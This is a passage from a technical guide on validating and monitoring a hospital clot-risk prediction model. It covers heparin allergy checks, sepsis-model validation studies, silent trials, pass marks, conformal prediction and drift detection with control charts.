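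A confirmed absence of allergy also goes out of date. Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia can begin 5 to 10 days after the first dose, when many patients have already gone home. The software should therefore reset the field to "never asked" whenever a patient has received heparin since the last answer.

If a patient was never asked about allergies, staff should ask, but the missing answer should not block the drug. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients have no information about heparin in their records, and one in 500 of them has had HIT. Giving them all heparin would put two patients at risk of a recurrence. Withholding it from them all would lead to 21 more clots, if prophylaxis cuts the clot rate from 4.3% to 2.2%, as Vanderbilt hopes. The one-in-500 figure is an assumption, but the true rate would have to be several times higher to reverse the conclusion.

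### False allergy labels

Many recorded allergies are wrong, and a strict check would deny those patients a useful drug. McMahon and Cuker (2015), in *Inappropriate Listing of Heparin As an Allergy in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched the records of two University of Pennsylvania Health System hospitals and found 903 patients with a new heparin allergy between 2004 and 2011. For 239 of them, doctors had added the label because they suspected current heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) and had ordered a test for it. In 100 of these 239 patients (42%), the clinical signs or the tests clearly pointed away from HIT.

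In August 2015, 68 of the 100 patients still had the label, and they had returned to hospital a total of 68 times. During the original stay, 68 of the 100 had received a substitute anticoagulant through a drip, and 45 of those met the criteria for major bleeding. The study can't show how much of the bleeding the substitute drugs caused, because it had no comparison group and most of the 45 met the criteria through a fall in hemoglobin or a transfusion, which are common in very ill patients.

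If VTE-AI's software read the allergy list and gave no prompt for patients with a heparin label, doctors would not be alerted even to those at high risk. It should still prompt the doctor but recommend a method without heparin, such as fondaparinux (another anticoagulant) or inflatable leg cuffs. It could also refer the label to a pharmacist for review. Removing a label carries a small risk because the standard antibody test occasionally misses HIT. *Pathogenic PF4/Polyvinylsulfonate ELISA-negative Antibodies in HIT* reports that functional tests on 500 patients with negative results found three who probably had it.

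Penicillin labels are wrong even more often. In *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care*, two clinics contacted 1,284 patients with a penicillin label, and 84 of the 87 who completed testing had no allergy. These 87 may have been the patients least likely to be allergic. Records aren't always corrected after a negative test. *A comprehensive landscape of AI applications in broad-spectrum drug interaction prediction* cites a study in which 7% of allergy records stayed unchanged.

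Incorrect allergy labels produce false alerts, which make doctors less likely to heed true ones. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. A new safeguard for heparin therefore has to find enough real cases to justify interrupting doctors.

### What each safeguard costs

Half of the trial's eligible admissions get prompts, or about 75 to 115 a month, which is a useful baseline for comparing the safeguards:

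| Safeguard | Extra alerts or work | Would it find the woman's HIT? |
|---|---|---|
| "Never asked" state, with a question at every admission | About 3,500 questions a month | Yes, if she knows about it |
| Question inside the existing prompt | No extra alerts; 75 to 115 patients to ask a month | Yes, if she knows about it |
| Check of past diagnoses, allergies and HIT tests | None unless it finds a match | No, the records are at another hospital |
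| Alert based on an automated HIT score | 55 to 436 alerts a month in one study | No, though it might detect a recurrence |
| Pharmacist review before the prompt | No extra alerts; 75 to 115 charts a month | Yes, if the pharmacist asks her or obtains her old records |
| Search of notes | Unknown; depends on false matches | Only if someone has mentioned it in a note |

The figure of 3,500 is the approximate monthly average of the 62,546 admissions in Vanderbilt's later data, which cover 18 months. Many hospitals already ask every patient about allergies, so they may only need to improve the question and add a place to store the answer.

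A question in the prompt takes less work because doctors answer it only for patients for whom the software is about to recommend heparin. However, a busy doctor may click "no" without asking. Zon, Sylvester and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic alerts to improve management of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia*, studied a similar requirement at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Doctors there had to fill in a four-part score for the probability of HIT before they could order an antibody test. The share of tests with a documented score rose from 31% to 100%, and the share that were justified by the score rose from 40% to 79%. Zon and colleagues acknowledge that some doctors may have entered false values to get the test. A heparin question should therefore include "don't know" as an answer, so that a doctor who hasn't asked can answer truthfully.

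### Past diagnoses and platelet counts

A search of past records can run in the background and should look for a heparin allergy, a diagnosis code for HIT, a positive antibody test and earlier orders for argatroban, which doctors use mainly when they suspect HIT. A match is a reason to ask about HIT but doesn't prove it, because codes can be wrong and many of McMahon and Cuker's patients received argatroban without having HIT. An antibody test still in progress should also suspend the recommendation, which would remove a few prompts without adding any.

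Platelet counts can reveal current heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), but after an episode the count recovers while the antibodies remain. Even a recent normal count therefore doesn't show that heparin is safe.

Low platelet counts also have many other causes. *Consequences of suspected heparin-induced thrombocytopenia in the ICU* (Ostermann, McIntyre and colleagues, 2012) reports that about half of intensive-care patients have low platelets and that heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) is the cause in fewer than 1%. The alert counts in the table come from *Computerised risk scores to guide recognition and diagnosis* (Gallo, Curry and Raschke, 2021), which calculated an automated HIT score for 34,342 patients on heparin over four months. A score of 3 or more flagged 1,744 patients, and the maximum score of 4 flagged 220. Doctors had tested only 6% of the patients flagged at the lower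 cut-off and 10% of those flagged at the higher. Among those tested, about one in 15 had HIT at the lower cut-off and fewer than one in four at the higher. The rates among the untested patients are unknown.

Austrian, Adelman and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT) computerized alert on provider behaviors*, tested a pop-up alert for patients on heparin whose platelets had fallen by half or below 100,000 per cubic millimetre. With the alert, doctors ordered a third more antibody tests and stopped heparin more often, but they didn't find more cases of HIT, and mortality didn't change. The researchers advise against such an alert.

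A low platelet count can still matter because of bleeding, and Walsh and colleagues list it as a temporary contraindication. Their protocol gives the limit as 50 platelets per microlitre, but a normal count is at least 150,000, so they must mean 50,000. A programmer who copied the printed figure would build a check that never finds a low count.

### Pharmacists and searches of notes

Pharmacist review adds no alerts for doctors, and a pharmacist with time to read the chart can notice what a query misses. At the University of California, San Francisco, Fogarty's hospital, the pharmacy system permanently stores a diagnosis of HIT. If a doctor later orders heparin, the system alerts a pharmacist, who calls the doctor. This also protects patients during future stays, but only if someone recorded the diagnosis and the heparin comes through the pharmacy.

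Reviewing every prompt would mean about three or four new charts a day at Vanderbilt. The hematologists in the children's trial did a similar review and ruled out about four in ten patients, so a high score alone is often a poor reason to treat. If pharmacists also reviewed charts only on weekdays, they would get to weekend prompts late or miss them.

Some evidence suggests that a staff procedure works better than a pop-up alert. After Brigham and Women's introduced an alert telling doctors to stop heparin when they ordered a HIT test, the share of cases in which heparin continued fell from 65% to 54%. The alert appeared less than once a day. *Impact of a multidisciplinary workflow on safety and management* reports that a joint procedure for staff cut the share of patients who received heparin while a test was pending from 54.2% to 20.0%. Correct documentation of heparin allergies rose from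 95% to 100%. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Searching notes would have caught the warning in the dialysis patient's chart. But in Madrid, 36 of the 41 allergies missing from the hospital's list were in the primary care system, and only 5 were in free text alone. A hospital in that position would gain more from connecting the two allergy lists than from searching notes. A simple search for "HIT" would also match "hit his head" and "HIT ruled out", so the team should run it on old notes and count the false matches before changing any prompt.

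Software can search many patients' notes. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a 19,785-patient randomized trial of a system that read both coded fields and free text and recalculated clot and bleeding risks every six hours. Hospital clots fell by a relative 46%, but the overall rate of prophylaxis did not rise, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. The result doesn't show whether reading the notes prevented any unsafe orders.

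For VTE-AI, the combination that takes the least work is a background search of past records and a question about heparin allergy in the existing prompt. The heparin order form would open only after the doctor answers. "No" would lead to heparin, "yes" to an alternative, and "don't know" to a pharmacist, who would talk to the patient or call the previous hospital that day. Whatever they learn should go on the allergy list as a coded entry, so that it also protects the patient when no risk model is involved.

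## Check that the model suits the hospital's own patients

A hospital with current laboratory values, complete diagnosis codes and a correct allergy list can still get bad scores if the model was trained on different kinds of patients. VTE-AI was trained on data from adults at one large referral hospital in Nashville, but its trial also covers three smaller hospitals that serve rural communities. Its high AUROC in Nashville doesn't show how well it will work at those three.

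### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

The same input can be less informative in other patients than it was in the training group. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services at one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. In some services, C-reactive protein and creatinine did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference between services.

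The AUROC can differ between two hospitals even if the model's weights suit both, because it depends on which patients are compared. A sepsis model easily ranks a man with septic shock above a man with a sprained ankle, but the ranking is harder when everyone is ill. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine acute hospitals. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

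Some groups may also be scarce in the training data. One kidney-injury model was trained on the records of American veterans, most of them men. When Cao and colleagues rebuilt it in 2022, the new version predicted less accurately for women than for men, both among veterans and at the University of Michigan. Updating it with Michigan's records largely closed the gap at Michigan but not among veterans.

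*Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 39 (11%) had tested the model at a hospital that supplied no training data. In those tests, the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower than in the original data. It fell by more than 0.05 in 38.6% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 9.1%. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.14, and a hospital can't tell in advance where in that range its own result will be.

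Some of the average loss comes from how the reviewers selected algorithms, not from the new hospitals. They recorded whichever algorithm did best in the original data, and the best performer's lead is usually due in part to luck. The review also relies on AUROC, which doesn't measure how far the predicted probabilities were off.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 as part of its EHR software, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

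Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the published counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
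| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients with an alert had it. In an editorial on the study, Habib (2021) reports that 95% of patients without an alert had no sepsis (the negative predictive value), which is little better than the 93% among all patients.

The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospitalizations in which it raised an alert.

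### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also described the 183 patients as a success because doctors might otherwise have missed them.

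The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it missed at 6. The threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC covers all thresholds. The argument about tuning is weak for the same reason, since the first version had fixed weights and a hospital could probably adjust little besides the threshold.

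Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

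Dutta and colleagues show how much the definition alone can matter. They compared the same patients' scores with three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3: suspected infection with new organ dysfunction | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1: signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
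| Adult Sepsis Event: blood culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | National surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition, more than twice the average loss that Rockenschaub and colleagues found between hospitals. Before the test, a hospital should therefore choose the definition that best matches the patients its doctors want to treat earlier.

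The timing of the score matters too. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. If the score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the doctor learns nothing new from it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar problem in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

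### Hospitals where the model did worse

Other tests of the first version gave better results than Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the published range as 0.47 to 0.83. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, from January 2020 to June 2022, examined why results varied. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer.

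The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. This fits the difference between emergency visitors and admitted patients at Mass General Brigham. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three factors, because a hospital with many cancer patients is likely to also have more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

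The pattern is mildly encouraging for VTE-AI because the model is moving from a referral hospital to hospitals that probably treat less complex cases. Its AUROC might rise there, but its predicted probabilities could still be wrong.

### The locally trained version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after it went live. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases with usable scores:

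| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version beat the first at every site. The first version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The study can't show how much of the gain came from local training, because all four systems trained the model locally and Epic had also changed the algorithm.

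A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so it would have missed many more patients at 37.

The last row of the table also affects how to read the 60%. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is back yet, because these scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If these patients are counted as missed, the model caught 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases (60% of the 69.9% left after the exclusion) and 54% of Emory's. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts will get fewer warnings from the same software.

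Doctors saw the alerts during this study, which may have made the model look better than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version went live.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Their AUROC of 0.89 is within the range of the other four systems, so the bias was probably not large. The model still raised many false alarms. At a threshold of 9, it flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

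It is less certain whether this version warns of sepsis before doctors suspect it. Its accuracy barely changed when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. The alerts' precision rose in the same comparison, so the restriction probably also changed which patients remained in the analysis. At the four other systems, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, cultures or antibiotics.

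### Compare the patients first

A hospital should start by comparing its own patients with the training group, which it can do without any predictions. For VTE-AI, each regional hospital would use a year of admissions to calculate the share of each admission type, the share with a central line, the share in each of the fifteen diagnosis groups, the median and missing rate of each measurement, and the clot rate. It should also calculate the share of patients who receive preventive drugs, which the model's inputs don't show.

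A model can still be accurate when its inputs differ between hospitals. If fewer patients at a rural hospital have central lines, their scores will be lower, but so will their true risk. The model can misjudge risk when the same inputs go with a different risk at each hospital. Suppose the coders in one hospital record only the main diagnosis, while Nashville's record every illness. A patient with pneumonia and an arrhythmia would get a lower score in the first hospital than an equally ill patient in Nashville.

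The team also needs to check how each hospital finds clots in its patients. A rural hospital may send a patient with sudden chest pain to Nashville before scanning the lungs. If doctors there diagnose a clot, the rural hospital's record shows none, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The team should follow transferred patients and count each clot at the hospital where it began.

### Run a silent trial

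The next step is a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients but clinicians don't see the results. This tests the real data feed without changing treatment, so alerts don't affect the outcomes. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe a programme at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that puts every model through a silent trial. They write that the trial's length depends on the outcome rate and on how far ahead the model predicts.

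The length can be estimated as:

months = events needed / (admissions per month × event rate) + time for the last outcomes to appear

The team needs more events to measure the observed-to-expected ratio more precisely. With n events and a true ratio of 1, the measured ratio will fall between e^(−1.96/√n) and e^(1.96/√n) about 95% of the time.

Vanderbilt's later data have about 48 clots a month. Suppose each regional hospital admits 300 adults a month and 5 in 1,000 develop a clot. These two figures are invented, and the hospitals should replace them with their own. The three hospitals together would then have 4.5 clots a month:

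| Clots | Likely range of the ratio | Time in Nashville | Time in the three regional hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.68 to 1.48 | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 2 months | 22 months |
| 400 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 8 months | 7 years |

One regional hospital alone would need more than five years to reach 100 clots, so a three-month silent trial can't show whether VTE-AI is well calibrated there. But with 900 admissions per hospital, the team can still estimate how often C-reactive protein is missing to within about two or three percentage points, count how many prompts doctors would get, and notice values in the wrong unit.

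To judge calibration sooner, the team can combine data from the three hospitals and add several years of past records. Past records have more complete diagnosis codes than a live query finds on day 2, so calibration measured on them may differ slightly from calibration in live use. But if the ratio from past records is already far from 1, the team has no reason to wait for the silent trial to finish before recalibrating.

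The VTE-AI trial will provide some evidence. At the planned size, its control group will have about 1,118 admissions and an expected clot rate of 4.3%, or 48 clots across all four hospitals. With so few clots, the observed-to-expected ratio could range from 0.75 to 1.33 by chance alone. The trial enrols only patients who score above 3.6%, so it won't show how often patients with lower scores get clots. Vanderbilt could check those patients separately because, like the control group, they get no prompts.

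### Check subgroups before launch

A model can perform acceptably on average and still fail for one group of patients. Walsh and colleagues plan to check VTE-AI by age, race and ethnicity, and insurance status. Yan and colleagues also compare patients by sex, language and neighbourhood income, and may use a different threshold or a separate model for a group when the model performs poorly for it. The VTE-AI team should also check by hospital, medical or surgical service, and metastatic cancer, since the model already ranks cancer patients less accurately in Nashville.

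Mass General Brigham's silent trial had subgroups similar to Vanderbilt's. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals). The critical access hospitals had only 102 cases in five and a half months, and their 95% confidence interval was 0.86 to 0.92. However, Epic's model was trained on data from the whole hospital group, while VTE-AI was trained only on data from Nashville.

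When a subgroup has very few events, its performance estimates can look precise but be unreliable. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, only one patient met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and only one met Sepsis-3. The reported AUROC was 0.04 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05) under the first definition and 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81) under the second. The intervals are narrow because resampling reuses the same single case, but another case could have had a very different score. Every subgroup result should therefore include the number of events.

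A low AUROC in a subgroup should also be interpreted carefully. Among patients the triage nurse had put in the most urgent category, the AUROC was 0.74, but these patients were hard to rank because nearly all were very ill and 18% developed sepsis. The observed-to-expected ratio shows more directly whether the model gives a group the wrong risk.

### Set the pass marks beforehand

The team should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) set eight such criteria in advance for models that detect chronic kidney disease. They include an AUROC of at least 0.85 and an average calibration error of at most 0.10, both measured on patients from another hospital.

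The second mark would be useless for models that predict clots. If 1.4% of patients develop a clot, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk would pass with a calibration error of 0.086, even though it predicts about seven times as many clots as occur. For rare events, the mark should apply to the ratio of observed to expected events.

Clinicians should help set the alert thresholds because they have to answer the alerts. Yan and colleagues show them a table of options. In their hypothetical example, one threshold produces 49 alerts a month, of which 31% are correct, and catches 75% of events. A higher threshold produces only 7 alerts a month, of which 54% are correct, but it catches just 19% of events.

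Pass marks for VTE-AI at the regional hospitals might look like this. The numbers are suggestions and don't come from Vanderbilt:

| Check | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All arrive in the right unit, and missing rates are within 10 points of Nashville's or have a known cause | Repair the feed and restart the silent trial |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, three hospitals combined, at least 100 clots | 0.8 to 1.25 | Recalibrate and test on new patients |
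| Clots caught above the threshold | At least half | Reconsider the threshold or don't launch |
| Prompts per day | No more than the ward doctors agreed to | Raise the threshold or assign more staff |
| Any subgroup with at least 25 clots | Ratio of 0.67 to 1.5 | Read the charts of the patients with clots |

The range for the main ratio is slightly wider than the variation expected by chance with 100 clots, so a well-calibrated model would usually pass. The subgroup range is about as wide as the variation expected by chance with 25 clots, so a team that checks ten subgroups should still expect an occasional chance failure.

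### Withhold scores for unfamiliar patients

A model that passes these tests will still meet individual patients unlike any it learned from. The software can try to detect them and show no score. One common method, split conformal prediction, uses past patients with known outcomes whom the developers kept out of training. It works in three steps:

1. For each of these n patients, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A large number means that the model was badly wrong.
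2. Sort the numbers. For a 90% target, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
3. For a new patient with predicted risk p, keep the label "event" if 1 − p is at most q, and keep "no event" if p is at most q.

If q is 0.3, a patient with a predicted risk of 85% keeps only the label "event", and the software shows it. A patient at 50% keeps neither label, so the software withholds the result. With a larger q, a patient can keep both labels, which is also a reason to withhold the result. On average, the labels kept will include the true outcome for at least 90% of new patients if they come from the same population as the n past patients.

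This basic version would work badly for clots. Ko and colleagues' regression, which is related to VTE-AI, gave about one patient in ten a risk above 2%. With such scores, q would be close to 0.02. The software would show "no clot" for patients below about 2% and withhold the result for almost everyone above that, including the patients who most need a prompt. It would still meet its 90% target. A rare outcome therefore needs one q for patients who have the event and another for those who don't.

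COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, uses conformal prediction to compare a new patient with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the patient resembles neither group, it labels the result indeterminate. Wong and colleagues note that COMPOSER's published accuracy is generally higher than that of the second version of Epic's sepsis model. In a before-and-after comparison published in 2024, Boussina and colleagues linked the introduction of COMPOSER to fewer deaths from sepsis. Neither result isolates the benefit of withholding scores, because the hospital introduced the whole system at once.

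### When the 90% guarantee fails

The conformal method's guarantee depends on new patients resembling the old ones, so it is weakest for the unfamiliar patients the method is meant to detect. Eniolade trained five models on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease, and then applied them to 97 patients from Boston. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58. The labels the conformal method kept included the true outcome for only 21% to 25% of the Boston patients, against a target of 90%.

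Logistic regression gave each of the 97 Boston patients a single, confident label and was right for 23.7% of them. That is exactly the share who had kidney disease, so the model seems to have labelled every patient as ill. Gradient boosting withheld a label from 53% of patients, but about half of the labels it gave were wrong.

This is weak evidence about real hospitals. The Boston patients came from a demonstration dataset meant for practice, and only 23 of them had kidney disease. Seven of the model's 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from India. Eniolade states these limits and calls the exercise a stress test.

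The study defined kidney disease in Boston from creatinine, which is also one of the models' inputs. A model that used creatinine properly should have ranked these patients well, even with seven other inputs missing. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that, besides the difference between the patients, something went wrong when the study matched the two datasets. The result still shows that a hospital can't trust a conformal guarantee from elsewhere. It has to recalculate q with its own patients and check how often the labels are right.

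As a simpler first step, VTE-AI could withhold the score, or mark it as uncertain, for any group with few or no clots in the training data, such as patients with an unknown admission type. This rule misses unusual combinations of inputs, but doctors can understand it, and it doesn't depend on an assumption about the population.

### One external validation or repeated local checks

Walsh and colleagues write that VTE-AI is going through local, recurring validation before the trial. They cite a 2023 article by Youssef and colleagues, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Researchers usually treat successful external validation, meaning a test at another hospital, as proof that a model is ready for wider use.

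The sepsis results support much of that position. The same software had AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems and needed thresholds from 14 to 37, so a test at one of them would have misled the others. A single test also goes out of date, as happened at Michigan, which switched off its sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic. And a locally trained model has different weights in each hospital, so a test at one hospital doesn't cover the version used at another.

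But local validation should not replace external validation altogether. By the estimate above, a small hospital would need years to see enough clots to judge VTE-AI on its own data, and until then its best evidence comes from similar hospitals. Outside tests also reduce the risk that a team approves a model it built or paid for. They can save other hospitals the work of installing a poor model, but only if those hospitals act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations still used the first version of Epic's model.

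Domenico and colleagues' planned test at Duke can show whether VTE-AI is worth installing outside Vanderbilt. Each of the three regional hospitals in Tennessee still has to check its own inputs and number of prompts, and the three should pool their clot cases to check the probabilities. They should repeat the check when a hospital opens a new service or changes its record system, and otherwise after every 100 new cases.

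## Watch the inputs for changes

By the earlier estimate, the three regional hospitals in the VTE-AI trial would need about 22 months to record 100 clots, and a fault could go unnoticed for that long if the team waited for them before checking the model. The inputs arrive on the day the model uses them, so the team can compare them with the training data every week or month. A change may come from a broken data feed, a new laboratory method or a different kind of patient. The team still needs outcomes to tell whether the predictions have become wrong, but an early warning gives it time to look for a cause.

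### What to log with each score

The team can check only the inputs it has stored. It can't reliably reconstruct them later from the EHR, because staff correct and backdate entries. Noori and colleagues collected their BEACON data with MedLog, a format they designed for recording each use of a medical AI model. They based it on syslog, the format in which computers and network devices record events. A MedLog record has nine fields. The last column of this table suggests how a hospital could fill them for VTE-AI:

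| Field | Content | For VTE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record number, time of the run, time the inputs were fetched | Morning run on day 2 |
| Model instance | Model and version | Weights, medians for missing values, alert threshold |
| User identity | Person or program that requested the score | Daily scoring program |
| Target identity | Patient or other subject of the prediction | Admission number |
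| Inputs | Data the model received | All 25 variables, with the age of each result and a mark on filled values |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Intermediate results | Each input's contribution to the log-odds |
| Outputs | What users receive | Risk of 4.1%, prompt shown |
| Outcomes | Later actions and events | Heparin ordered; clot or no clot |
| User feedback | Ratings or comments | Reason for dismissing the prompt |

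The software opens the record when a run starts and adds the outcome later, so even a failed run is recorded. This would have helped at Michigan, where the scoring program failed on 10 days. Marking filled-in values distinguishes a measured sodium of 138 from the 138 that VTE-AI substitutes when the result is missing. The record also needs the age of each result, because BEACON's scores fell as lactate results got older.

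Hospitals with little computing capacity can store only the header, the model and the output, but then they can't check the inputs. Noori and colleagues also allow hospitals to save space by keeping detailed records only for risky cases, though they acknowledge that this biases the data. If Vanderbilt kept only the records of patients above the alert threshold, it would miss a fault that lowered scores. A VTE-AI record is short enough to keep for every patient, but it contains patient data, so it needs the same protection as the EHR.

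### Missing values on a control chart

A control chart plots a rate over time between two limits, and a point outside them calls for an investigation. If a share p of patients normally lacks a value and each period has n admissions, the usual limits are:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the rate. If nothing has changed, a point falls outside the limits about once in 370 periods.

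Tillman and colleagues had no sodium result for 21,402 of their 132,330 original admissions (16.2%) and 13,157 of the 62,546 later ones (21.0%). The later data cover 18 months, or about 3,475 admissions a month, which gives:

standard error = √(0.1617 × 0.8383 / 3,475) = 0.00625

limits = 14.3% to 18.0%

size of the rise = (0.2104 − 0.1617) / 0.00625 = 7.8 standard errors

If the rate rose to 21.0% at the start of 2021, a monthly chart would have shown it in January. The published figures are averages over the whole period, so the rate may have risen more gradually.

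The alarm would have been correct, but it wouldn't have shown that any patient was at risk. Half of the known sodium values lie between 135 and 140. For a patient in that range, using 138 instead of the true value changes the predicted odds of a clot by 6% at most. A patient who should score 3.7% might score 3.5% and trigger no prompt, but few patients are that close to the threshold.

The same rise would be harder to detect in a small hospital. With 300 admissions a month, the limits are 9.8% and 22.6%, so 21.0% looks normal. Pooling three months of data lowers the upper limit to 19.9%, which is low enough to flag a rate of 21.0%. False alarms are more likely in a large hospital, because the limits are narrower and the formula assumes that the true rate never varies, although testing changes with seasons, holidays and staff. The team should compare the formula's limits with the spread of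 monthly rates over a year or two, and widen the limits if normal months often fall outside them.

### The population stability index

A missing-data rate doesn't show whether the recorded values have changed. The population stability index (PSI) compares two distributions after sorting the values into groups:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the original patients in group i, and qᵢ is the share of the new patients in that group. The index is zero if the shares are identical in every group. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) treat values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and higher values as a large one.

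For sodium, with results grouped as missing or known, the PSI is only 0.016, which doesn't trigger an alarm. The control chart does give an alarm because it compares the change with chance variation, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. The PSI measures the size of the change, whatever the number of patients.

The PSI can also be low when an important input changes. Trauma admissions at Vanderbilt quadrupled between the two periods, yet the PSI for type of admission is 0.088, just under the usual threshold. The PSI is even less sensitive to changes in rare inputs. Only 2.9% of the original patients had a central line, the input with the largest effect in VTE-AI. If a fault left half of these lines out of the data, the predicted odds for each affected patient would be too low by a factor of 3.13, but the PSI would be only 0.01. A control chart would catch the fault, because the share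 of patients with a recorded line would drop by about five standard errors in a month.

In small samples, the index can be high by chance. With ten groups and 100 new patients, it averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. A regional hospital can reduce this effect by using fewer groups or comparing data over longer periods.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets of patients came from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice for measurements, compares the share of patients at or below each value x:

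D = largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

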